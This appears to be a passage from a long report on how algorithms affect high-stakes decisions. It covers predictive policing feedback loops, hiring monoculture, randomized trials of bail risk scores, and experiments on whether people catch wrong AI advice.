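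The feedback loop needs only the locations of past incidents, so PredPol's reply to such criticism, that its software uses no data on race, does not address it. A better objection is that people may buy or use drugs far from where they live, which would make the survey a poor guide to where drug crime happens. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, answers in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the loop would appear even if the estimates were wrong.

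Evidence from actual police work is thinner. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not study predictions that any police force had received, and that companies' secrecy about their data has prevented most independent reviews. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018 by PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and two colleagues, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when the algorithm directed patrols and days when crime analysts did. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it does not show that either was unbiased, because both worked from police records.

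The loop is also weaker for crimes that residents report themselves. If reports carry half the weight in the urn model and reflect true crime rates, the 60–40 split between two equal districts gradually evens out to 50–50. With crime rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B ends up with 53.6 per cent of patrols, only slightly more than its 52.4 per cent share of crime. Runaway policing is a greater danger for drug offences than for burglary, because drug offences often have no victim to call the police.

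Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't change the software. Police would discard a share of the incidents they discover, and a larger share in districts they visit more often. In the example with equal crime, A receives 60 per cent of patrols, so the police discard 60 per cent of its six new records and keep 2.4. They discard 40 per cent of B's four new records and also keep 2.4. The new data now match the equal crime rates, and the recorded shares gradually move towards 50–50. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected system settled close to the estimated rates of drug use.

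The correction works only if officers find the same proportion of crime wherever they go. If they search people more readily in A, the correction does not remove the resulting extra arrests. The researchers acknowledge that their correction may fail when records misstate crime in this way, as real records often do.

### One model, many employers

A prejudiced recruiter does less damage if the next employer has different prejudices. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one in five good candidates. If their errors are unrelated, about three good candidates in 10,000 will fail at all five. If they all use the same model, 2,000 will. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes now fall on the same people. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*.

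Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. As *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises their result, firms that share an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use their own, less accurate method. With a shared algorithm, the second firm to hire gets no independent assessment of the people the first firm passed over.

Using different language models may not restore that variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more than 350 models and found that they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

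The first large body of evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics trained its models for particular clients, using at least 50 of the client's current staff in a role as examples of success. The 1,746 positions in the data shared 555 models, and 42 of those models served more than one employer. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent received a negative recommendation for all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of about 42 per cent, fewer than 0.02 per cent would have.

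Some of that excess may reflect real differences between applicants, since someone poorly suited to one job may also be poorly suited to similar ones. The researchers therefore looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections were about as scattered as they would be by chance. But the economists had designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to be rejected everywhere. The comparison can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences in ability.

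In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. When they restricted the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

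*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined the same risk in ten language models, each from a different developer. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations while the researchers varied the name and graduation date of one applicant. The researchers tested each model before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other applicant. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent.

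Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications rather than shared prejudice. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Afterwards, the exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for the older group and 14.5 per cent for the younger. These figures probably overstate how many people would fail across a whole job market, because each applicant faced only one rival and might have beaten another. The models were also fairly small, able to run on a single chip, and they assessed short profiles rather than full CVs.

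Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan point out that in a market with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten candidates will be left without work whether employers use one algorithm or 90. Even if employers share a ranking, the candidate ranked second may well get the next job. They also argue that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find, because an investigator has only one ranking to examine. They are more concerned about the loss of independent opinions, and the likelihood that a single algorithm will favour familiar kinds of candidate over promising but uncertain ones. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the lost information, though they are unsure whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk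 to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

The argument about fixed numbers is sound for a single round of hiring. Over several years, though, it matters whether the same ten people are out of work every time or different people each time, because long unemployment harms health and prospects. The argument also fails where there is no fixed number of places. If every benefits office uses the same faulty fraud detector, a family that loses its payments does not free up a payment for someone else.

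### When a flaw comes to light

The health algorithm reached tens of millions of people each year before anyone noticed its bias. Its manufacturer, hospitals, doctors and patients all missed it, as Obermeyer says in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. Anyone who checked the scores against later costs would have found them accurate for both races. The bias showed only when researchers compared the scores with diagnoses and blood tests, which measured illness more directly.

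Someone therefore has to decide what the model ought to predict before testing it. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, recommends this as the first step. The test can require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, to identify which of several labels would produce the least bias.

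Standard measures of accuracy can favour the wrong model. Cowgill shows that a model fits past hiring records best when recruiters were consistently biased, because consistent decisions are easy to predict. Publishing the formula may not help much either, because a model can deduct points for inexperience and still benefit inexperienced applicants if recruiters used to penalise them more heavily.

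Averages can also hide *adverse impact*. American regulators generally find it when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is too large to be chance. Across all pymetrics jobs, Black applicants passed at 90 per cent of the white rate, so the company appeared to meet the standard. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11 per cent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions had received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. The researchers could find this only because pymetrics gave them its data under an agreement that gave the company no veto over their work.

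Repair then depends on the model's owner. Omar reports in *Unabashed Bias* that the maker of the health algorithm publicly defended its accuracy for its original purpose and told hospitals to make sure underserved patients received care. But the maker also confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new label that combined cost with illness. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the new version reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

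Police can't fully check a model's predictions against actual crime, because nobody has a complete count of the crimes they did not record. In such fields, an institution can learn about its errors only by sometimes acting against the model's advice. A police force can send a few patrols to randomly chosen streets, and an employer can interview some applicants with low scores. Courts can't jail or release people at random to collect data, so researchers have relied on differences between judges, comparing lenient and strict ones in New York. If all judges followed the same score, researchers could no longer make that comparison, and a mistake in the score would be much harder to find.

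## How to measure whether advice improves decisions

To measure how AI advice affects decisions, researchers compare decisions made by the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. An audit of the model, like the one that exposed the health algorithm's bias, can show that the model is flawed but can't measure this effect, because people may ignore an accurate model or follow it in cases where they would have done better alone.

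### Human alone, AI alone and human with AI

A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic model needs to know whether its doctors do better with the model than without it. If the hospital is considering letting the model work unsupervised, it needs to know whether doctors using the model do better than the model alone. The answers can differ, and a short formula shows how.

Suppose each decision is a choice between two options, one of them right. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *u* the rate at which reviewers overturn right advice, and *c* the rate at which they overturn wrong advice. The final decision is right when the reviewer keeps right advice or overturns wrong advice, so

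team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

As before, the reviewer improves on the model only if *c*/*u* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

In a hypothetical case, a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. When the reviewer sees the model's advice, they overturn 10 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice, so team accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The advice makes the reviewer six percentage points more accurate, but following the model every time would be four points more accurate still. This reviewer is five times as likely to overturn wrong advice as right advice, and would have to be more than nine times as likely to outperform the model.

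If the same reviewer responds the same way to a model that is 60 per cent accurate, team accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The team is 14 percentage points more accurate than the model, but the reviewer would have been right more often without it. A vendor who compared the team only with the model could present this as a success.

| Model's accuracy | Human alone | Human with AI | Ratio *c*/*u* needed to improve on the model |
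|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 4 |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 9 |

With these override rates, the human and the model together do better than either alone only if the model's accuracy is between 75 and 83 per cent. Above 83 per cent, the same reviewer doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong well enough to improve on the model's accuracy.

Comparing reviewers' decisions with their unaided work shows where the gains and losses come from. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would disagree with 20 per cent of right advice and 80 per cent of wrong advice. Seeing the advice lowers those rates to 10 and 50 per cent. With the better model, the reviewer gains nine percentage points of accuracy by disagreeing less often with right advice and loses three by accepting errors they would have avoided alone.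 With the worse model, the reviewer gains six points and loses 12.

People and AI systems often make mistakes on the same cases. A blurred scan, for example, can mislead both the radiologist and the software. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many laboratory studies miss this because they use simulated advice with a preset accuracy. If a researcher places the simulated errors at random, many will fall on easy cases where people can spot them, and the experiment will overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

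Face matching suits the three-way comparison because the right answer is known. Participants see two photographs and judge whether they show the same person, with or without a model's prediction. In the earlier studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews, people with AI help never did better than the AI alone. This result doesn't support adding a human reviewer to improve accuracy, but it also doesn't show whether the AI alone did better than people alone.

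### Randomly showing or hiding the advice

A court that adopts a risk score may differ from other courts, and it may change its bail policy at the same time. Researchers can avoid these problems by showing the advice in a random selection of cases and hiding it in the rest. A human still decides every case, so a court can allow such a trial even if the law forbids letting a formula decide.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how cases were assigned in the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the upcoming numbers, so they could not steer cases into one group. Enrolment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published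 analyses use interim data on 1,891 people at their first arrest in the study, about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled.

The printout raised the judge's agreement with the formula by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect is probably between about two and ten points. But more agreement doesn't mean the judge's decisions improved, and the share of people who received cash bail hardly changed.

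Comparing later arrests also cannot show on its own whether advice improved decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a standard A/B test, which compares average results between two groups, can measure an effect on decisions or on outcomes but cannot easily relate the two. Arrests might fall because the judge made better decisions, or because the judge set cash bail for far more people and kept them in jail.

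### Counting errors that nobody can see

The statistician Kosuke Imai and his co-authors solve this problem with *potential outcomes*, the results that would follow from each possible decision. In the version applied to the Wisconsin trial, the important outcome is what a defendant would do after a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge can err either by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again or by setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Because of selective labels, nobody can observe the second kind of error.

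Randomisation makes it possible to estimate how the advice changes the proportion of people given unnecessary cash bail. Apart from chance differences, the groups with and without advice contain the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. If the judge gives signature bonds to a larger share of them when the advice is available, the share given unnecessary cash bail must fall by the same amount.

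The counts from the first Wisconsin analysis, with one year of follow-up, show how this works:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the PSA, the share of people who received a signature bond and were arrested again fell by 1.07 percentage points. The share who received one and were not arrested again rose by 0.67 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by 0.67 points. Together, these changes amount to about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for this simple calculation runs from nine fewer errors to five or six more, so the data are compatible with the tool being useful, useless or mildly harmful.

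Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics. They found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests, and described their estimates as relatively precise.

The two kinds of error need not count equally. If unnecessary cash bail is ℓ times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest, the change in total harm is

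(change in signature bonds with a new arrest) − ℓ × (change in signature bonds without one)

where both changes are shares of all cases. D’Amour shows that this is equivalent to combining two figures that many institutions already track, the rate at which they approve people and the share of all cases that end in a bad outcome after approval. A lender could therefore use the method to test whether a credit model helps its loan officers.

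The method has three main assumptions. First, the choice to show or hide the advice must be random, or researchers must be able to adjust for whatever influenced it. Second, the advice must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge announced a high score in court and hearing it changed the defendant's behaviour. Third, advice in one case must not affect the judge's decision in another, though it easily can when a judge uses a model for a long time.

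### Estimating what the formula would have done alone

The PSA never decided a case on its own in Dane County, but its recommendation exists for every case. If the judge gave a signature bond where the formula recommended cash bail, the defendant's later record shows which was right. But among the 943 cases decided without the PSA, the judge set cash bail for 89 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, and no record shows what they would have done if given one.

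The researchers therefore calculate the best and worst cases for the formula. In the best case all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, so the formula was right and the judge wrong every time, and in the worst case none would have, so the judge was right every time. The two extremes are 178 decisions apart, or 19 percentage points of accuracy. Using both arms of the trial narrows this range, because the judge gave signature bonds to somewhat different people when the printout was available.

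Even in its best case, the formula did poorly on unnecessary bail. It recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the unaided judge gave signature bonds, more than twice the number for whom it recommended signature bonds and the judge set cash bail. Most people with signature bonds had no new arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues then calculated how bad unnecessary bail would have to be for the judge to be the better choice. The judge was preferable if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond that ended in a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as one that ended in a violent arrest. Below those values, the data did not show which was better. The formula was not clearly better at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

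Researchers can use the same trial data to test models that didn't exist at the time. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open language model long since surpassed by newer systems, the facts behind each PSA score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have set unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge. A county could test a current model on the same files without a new trial, provided it made sure the outcomes were not in the model's training data.

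The researchers also looked for the kinds of cases where the judge should see the PSA. For new arrests, under the best rule they found, the judge would see it only when the two main scores were fairly high and the violence warning flag was on. Compared with never showing the PSA, this rule would prevent about one error per 100 cases.

### The Utah trial and the triage score

The Utah trial covers 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The researchers randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group, and they followed people for two years. Here the PSA clearly changed what judges did. Judges released 23.6 per cent of people without cash bail when they had the PSA and 18.3 per cent when they did not, with a confidence interval for the difference of roughly four to seven points.

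Applying the Wisconsin method to the percentages that Imai and colleagues report gives an encouraging result. Per 1,000 cases, judges with the PSA released about 45 more people who were not arrested again and about eight more who were, compared with judges without it. This is about 36 fewer errors, with a confidence interval of roughly 19 to 53. Decisions with the PSA are better overall as long as unnecessary cash bail is at least a fifth as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. This rough calculation uses rounded figures and does not adjust for the details of the cases.

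The Utah results probably differ from Wisconsin's partly because the Utah judges were harsher than the formula, while the Dane County judge was more lenient. Advice to release can correct a judge who sets cash bail too often, but it is less useful to a judge who seldom does. The same score may help in one courthouse and make no difference in another.

The calculation still treats cash bail as correct for everyone who would be arrested again if released, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. Imai and colleagues designed the *triage score* framework to remove this limitation. It assigns a value to each decision based on what would happen with and without cash bail. A county could give cash bail a high value when it prevents an arrest, a lower value when the person would be arrested either way, and the lowest value when it leads to an arrest that release would have avoided.

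Since nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, the framework needs stronger assumptions. Its values must be additive, meaning that each is the sum of one part that depends on what happened and another that depends on what would have happened under the other decision, with no term for the combination. The researchers must also have recorded everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the later outcome. That is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because judges worked from files without a hearing. The researchers obtained the arresting officers' statements and used a language model to turn the text into numbers they could adjust for. But a judge might remember a defendant from an earlier case, and the files would not show it.

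The researchers report which system does better under different assumptions about the harm of cash bail, the harm of an arrest that follows it and the regret over a worse choice. They deliberately give no single verdict on the PSA. Assuming more harm from cash bail generally favours judges with the PSA. Adding some regret over unnecessary bail also favours them at first, but this effect weakens as regret grows, because the formula then gives more weight to arrests that bail could have prevented. Two officials who accept the trial's results can therefore disagree about whether the PSA helped if they disagree about how much harm bail does.

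### Ability to discriminate and willingness to flag

Accuracy can stay the same while the errors change. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their willingness to raise an alarm. Let *H* be the hit rate, such as the share of scans with bleeding that a radiologist flags, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of healthy scans that they flag. The function *z* converts a rate to a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. Then

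sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. A lower criterion means the person needs less evidence to raise an alarm. A radiologist who flags 80 per cent of bleeds and 20 per cent of healthy scans has a *d*′ of 1.68 and a criterion of 0. A colleague who flags 90 per cent of bleeds and 34.5 per cent of healthy scans has the same *d*′ but a criterion of −0.44. They are equally good at telling the scans apart, but the colleague misses half as many bleeds and sends many more healthy people for further tests.

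*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an online experiment with 290 people in Britain. Each participant saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received GPT-4 recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time, with or without explanations, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with no help, recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 without explanations and by 0.34 with them, each with a standard error of 0.06. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not change the criterion significantly.

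Participants who saw recommendations were therefore more willing to say that a theme was present. In a forensic laboratory, a similar shift would mean more false matches, even if the overall error rate stayed the same. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but they were no less prone to the shift. Even these participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the result does not show that forensic experts would react the same way.

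The theory also applies to spotting wrong advice. In the team accuracy formula, *c* is then the hit rate and *u* is the false-alarm rate. The reviewer who overturned 50 per cent of wrong advice and 10 per cent of right advice has a *d*′ of 1.28, and makes the results of the 90 per cent model worse. Under the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves with equal spread, this reviewer could improve the results slightly by overruling the model only in the clearest cases. At the best threshold, the reviewer would overturn about 14 per cent of wrong advice and 1 per cent of right advice, for a team accuracy of 90.6 per cent. A larger gain would require better discrimination, through more information or more skill.

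### Weight on advice

Much advice is a number, such as a dose or a probability, so researchers want to know how far people move towards it. They ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. The usual measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the risk of a stroke at 30 per cent, then sees a model's estimate of 70 per cent and settles on 50, the doctor has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it.

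The right weight to give advice depends on how accurate the adviser and the decision-maker each are. Suppose a doctor's estimates of how long patients will stay in hospital have a typical error of four days and a model's have one of two days, with no consistent bias and no relation between the errors. The best weight on the model is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8, which reduces the typical error to 1.8 days. Weighting the two estimates equally gives a typical error of 2.2 days, which is worse than using the model alone. A study that finds people give advice little weight therefore can't show that they are making a mistake unless it also measures the accuracy of both the people and the advice.

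Averages can also mislead. A mean weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or that half the people adopt it and half ignore it. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, evaluators chose radiation doses for patients with lung or liver cancer, first without AI and then with it. Most tests found no significant shift in the average dose, but evaluators changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 34 of 72 for liver cancer. Individual lung-cancer evaluators changed anywhere from none to all of their decisions. Increases and decreases can cancel out in an average, and with so few evaluators the tests could also have missed a real shift.

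The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and tiny differences between them can produce enormous weights. Asking for a first estimate is also a form of cognitive forcing, so the measure may underestimate how much weight people give advice in a workplace where the model's number is on the screen from the start.

### When people get used to a model

A judge who has seen a thousand risk scores may use the next one differently from the first. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people take advice, urges researchers to study advice as an exchange that changes over time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

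Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. Suppose researchers compare doctors at their 200th case:

| Doctor's experience of the model | Right decisions at the 200th case |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time | 88% |
| Has had it throughout | 84% |
| Had it until now, then loses it | 76% |

The *immediate effect* compares doctors using the model for the first time with doctors who never had it, and is plus eight points here. The *habituation effect* compares constant use with first use, and is minus four here. Their sum is the *global effect* of plus four, which is what a hospital would gain by using the model in every case. The *skilling effect* compares doctors who lose the model with those who never had it. It is minus four here, so the doctors have become worse at working alone.

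Trials like those in Wisconsin and Utah, where the same judge decides some cases with the score and others without it, mix these effects. The judge decides today's case without the score but saw one yesterday, so the comparison group is not really unaided. The judge also sees scores only half the time, and may adapt to them less than in normal use. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over between the Wisconsin cases and found none, but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

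The error can be large. Suppose constant use of an AI model that is right 90 per cent of the time would gradually make doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplified model of growing automation bias, this would add 16 points to the doctors' accuracy, because the extra agreement is right nine times out of ten. A long trial that showed the advice in half the cases would detect only eight of those points. If doctors instead tired of false alarms and began ignoring the advice, the trial would overstate the AI model's benefit in constant use.

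Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers instead of the cases. Some doctors would always have the model, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at staggered times. This design separates all four effects but needs many participants. In their simulations of automation bias, the staggered trial needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the global effect with less total error than case-by-case randomisation when full exposure raised agreement by 10 points, and about 175 when it raised agreement by 20 points. A county court has only a handful of judges, but it could join other courts in a larger trial, though only if judges in different groups did not influence one another.

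Short experiments are even worse at detecting a loss of skill. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that most studies cover a brief period and some record only a single decision. Many also use low-stakes tasks that require little expertise. A volunteer who loses nothing by being wrong may check the model's advice less carefully than a doctor treating a patient, or overrule it more freely than a doctor who fears being sued.

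### Disputed answers and unequal errors

Every accuracy measure depends on what researchers count as a right decision. If police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood, a study of bail decisions that uses rearrest as evidence of a mistaken release will find more mistakes there. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because the distortion affects cases with and without advice. A risk score could even appear to improve judges' decisions by helping them anticipate uneven policing. Uneven policing distorts records of missed court dates less, but no recorded outcome shows whether a judge was right to be merciful.

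Checking fairness between groups requires measuring *u* and *c* separately for each group. A reviewer may overturn harsh advice for one group and accept it for another, and the overall values will hide the difference. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the Wisconsin judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, with little effect on racial differences. In the raw counts, the judge set cash bail for 17 of 81 non-white women without the PSA and six of 73 with it. With numbers this small, in one of several subgroups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

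Larger trials would help, but a court would need roughly four times as many cases to measure a difference in effect between two equal-sized groups as precisely as the overall effect. With the same number of cases, the margin of error for that difference is about twice the margin for the whole trial. In the simple Wisconsin calculation, that would be about 15 percentage points in either direction.

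## Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

Reviewers catch some wrong advice but miss much of it. In medical experiments, doctors who received wrong advice still reached the right answer in a fifth to two-thirds of cases. This was usually well below their accuracy without the advice. Child-welfare workers in one American county did better, probably because they had information that the model lacked.

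### A model that stops working

A hospital's AI model may work well for months and then fail, for example because of a software fault or a cyberattack. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident doctors and 11 were more experienced.

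The researchers told participants that the AI model had a tested accuracy of 96 per cent, but had edited its recommendations by hand. The model was right in nine of the first ten trials, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten trials to 58 per cent in the last ten. Half of them also judged each recording before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of these earlier judgments did not fall significantly. The decline therefore came from participants giving up right answers for the model's wrong ones, rather than from the recordings getting harder.

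In the last ten trials, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they overturned the advice. Their 58 per cent accuracy is therefore also the share of wrong advice they overturned, which is *c* in the team accuracy formula. Random guessing would have overturned about half of it.

The same formula shows that participants rejected good advice when the model worked. The model was right nine times out of ten and participants were right 81 per cent of the time, so they overturned between 10 and 21 per cent of the right advice, depending on how much of the wrong advice they caught. If they had always followed the model, they would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Once the model began to fail, they were more accurate than the model but less accurate than they were without its advice.

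Only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Yet the decline was noticeable, since someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone would expect to disagree with about three of the first ten recommendations and eight of the last ten. Participants seem to have doubted themselves instead of blaming the model. Their confidence in their unaided judgments fell sooner than their trust in the model, even though those judgments were as accurate as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent gave the model too much authority.

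The failure was more extreme than most real ones, since few models go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last ten trials, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording with each sound, as a further clue that something was wrong, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the bad advice. Participants also never met a patient, whereas doctors in a clinic would have more evidence to check the model's advice against, but also more distractions.

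*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice did more damage. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

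### Which errors people correct

The doctors had to find the errors themselves, but errors were much easier to see in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in versions with four correct answers and 2 in versions with only one. A random half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

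When the original mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. On average, their marks were 1.58 points away from the fair one with the AI label and 1.38 points away with the colleague label, a difference of 14 per cent. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. The unadjusted figure is also a reasonable estimate because they assigned the labels at random. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

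If judges behaved in the same way, they would tend to miss needless detentions, which selective labels already make hard to discover.

However, the label explains only a small part of what the teachers missed. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark of 5, their own marks were off by almost half of the three-point error. Some may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve exactly 8, but many were probably anchored by the 5, whoever they thought had given it.

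People might miss small errors but still catch disastrous ones. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants used nine facts about each American pupil, such as the family's socio-economic status and the pupil's favourite subject, to predict how the pupil had ranked in a national maths test. They received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, and 184 could adjust it.

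Participants adjusted 64 per cent of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60 per cent of those in the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off. When they adjusted a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 11.3 percentiles if the error was smaller and 9.6 if it was large. The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from the model or a person. Overall, their changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make changes.

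This is less surprising than it sounds, because participants had the same nine facts as the model. The model made its worst errors on pupils whose profiles would mislead a person too, such as one whose background suggested a low score but who came near the top. Participants also never learned whether their changes had helped. The experiment therefore gives reason to worry about reviewers who see only the model's inputs, but little evidence about reviewers who know more.

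### Experts with a useful model

Experts can benefit from a model on average and still make new errors because of it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. With the model's help, their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

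The researchers also checked which side of 25 per cent each estimate fell on, because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells to work reliably. On this measure, the advice did more harm than good. In 67 of the 560 aided judgments, the expert moved their estimate across 25 per cent to agree with the model, 29 times from the wrong side to the right one and 38 times from the right side to the wrong one.

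The study's "7 per cent automation bias rate" is those 38 cases as a share of all aided judgments. Experts accepted more than 7 per cent of the wrong advice, because the model was wrong in only some of those judgments. But the model may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert who first estimated 27 per cent might have said 23 per cent two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often this happens.

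The experts did seem to distinguish good advice from bad. They gave the model's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates their ability somewhat, because a second look tends to correct an unusually bad first estimate. The model is usually closer to the truth in such cases, so the expert would have moved towards its answer even without the advice.

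In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and two colleagues, more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with help from a model that performed better than about three-quarters of them. On average, the help did not make them more accurate. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the radiologists did not ignore the model. Their assessments moved towards the model's, and were more accurate than without it when its predictions were confident, but less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

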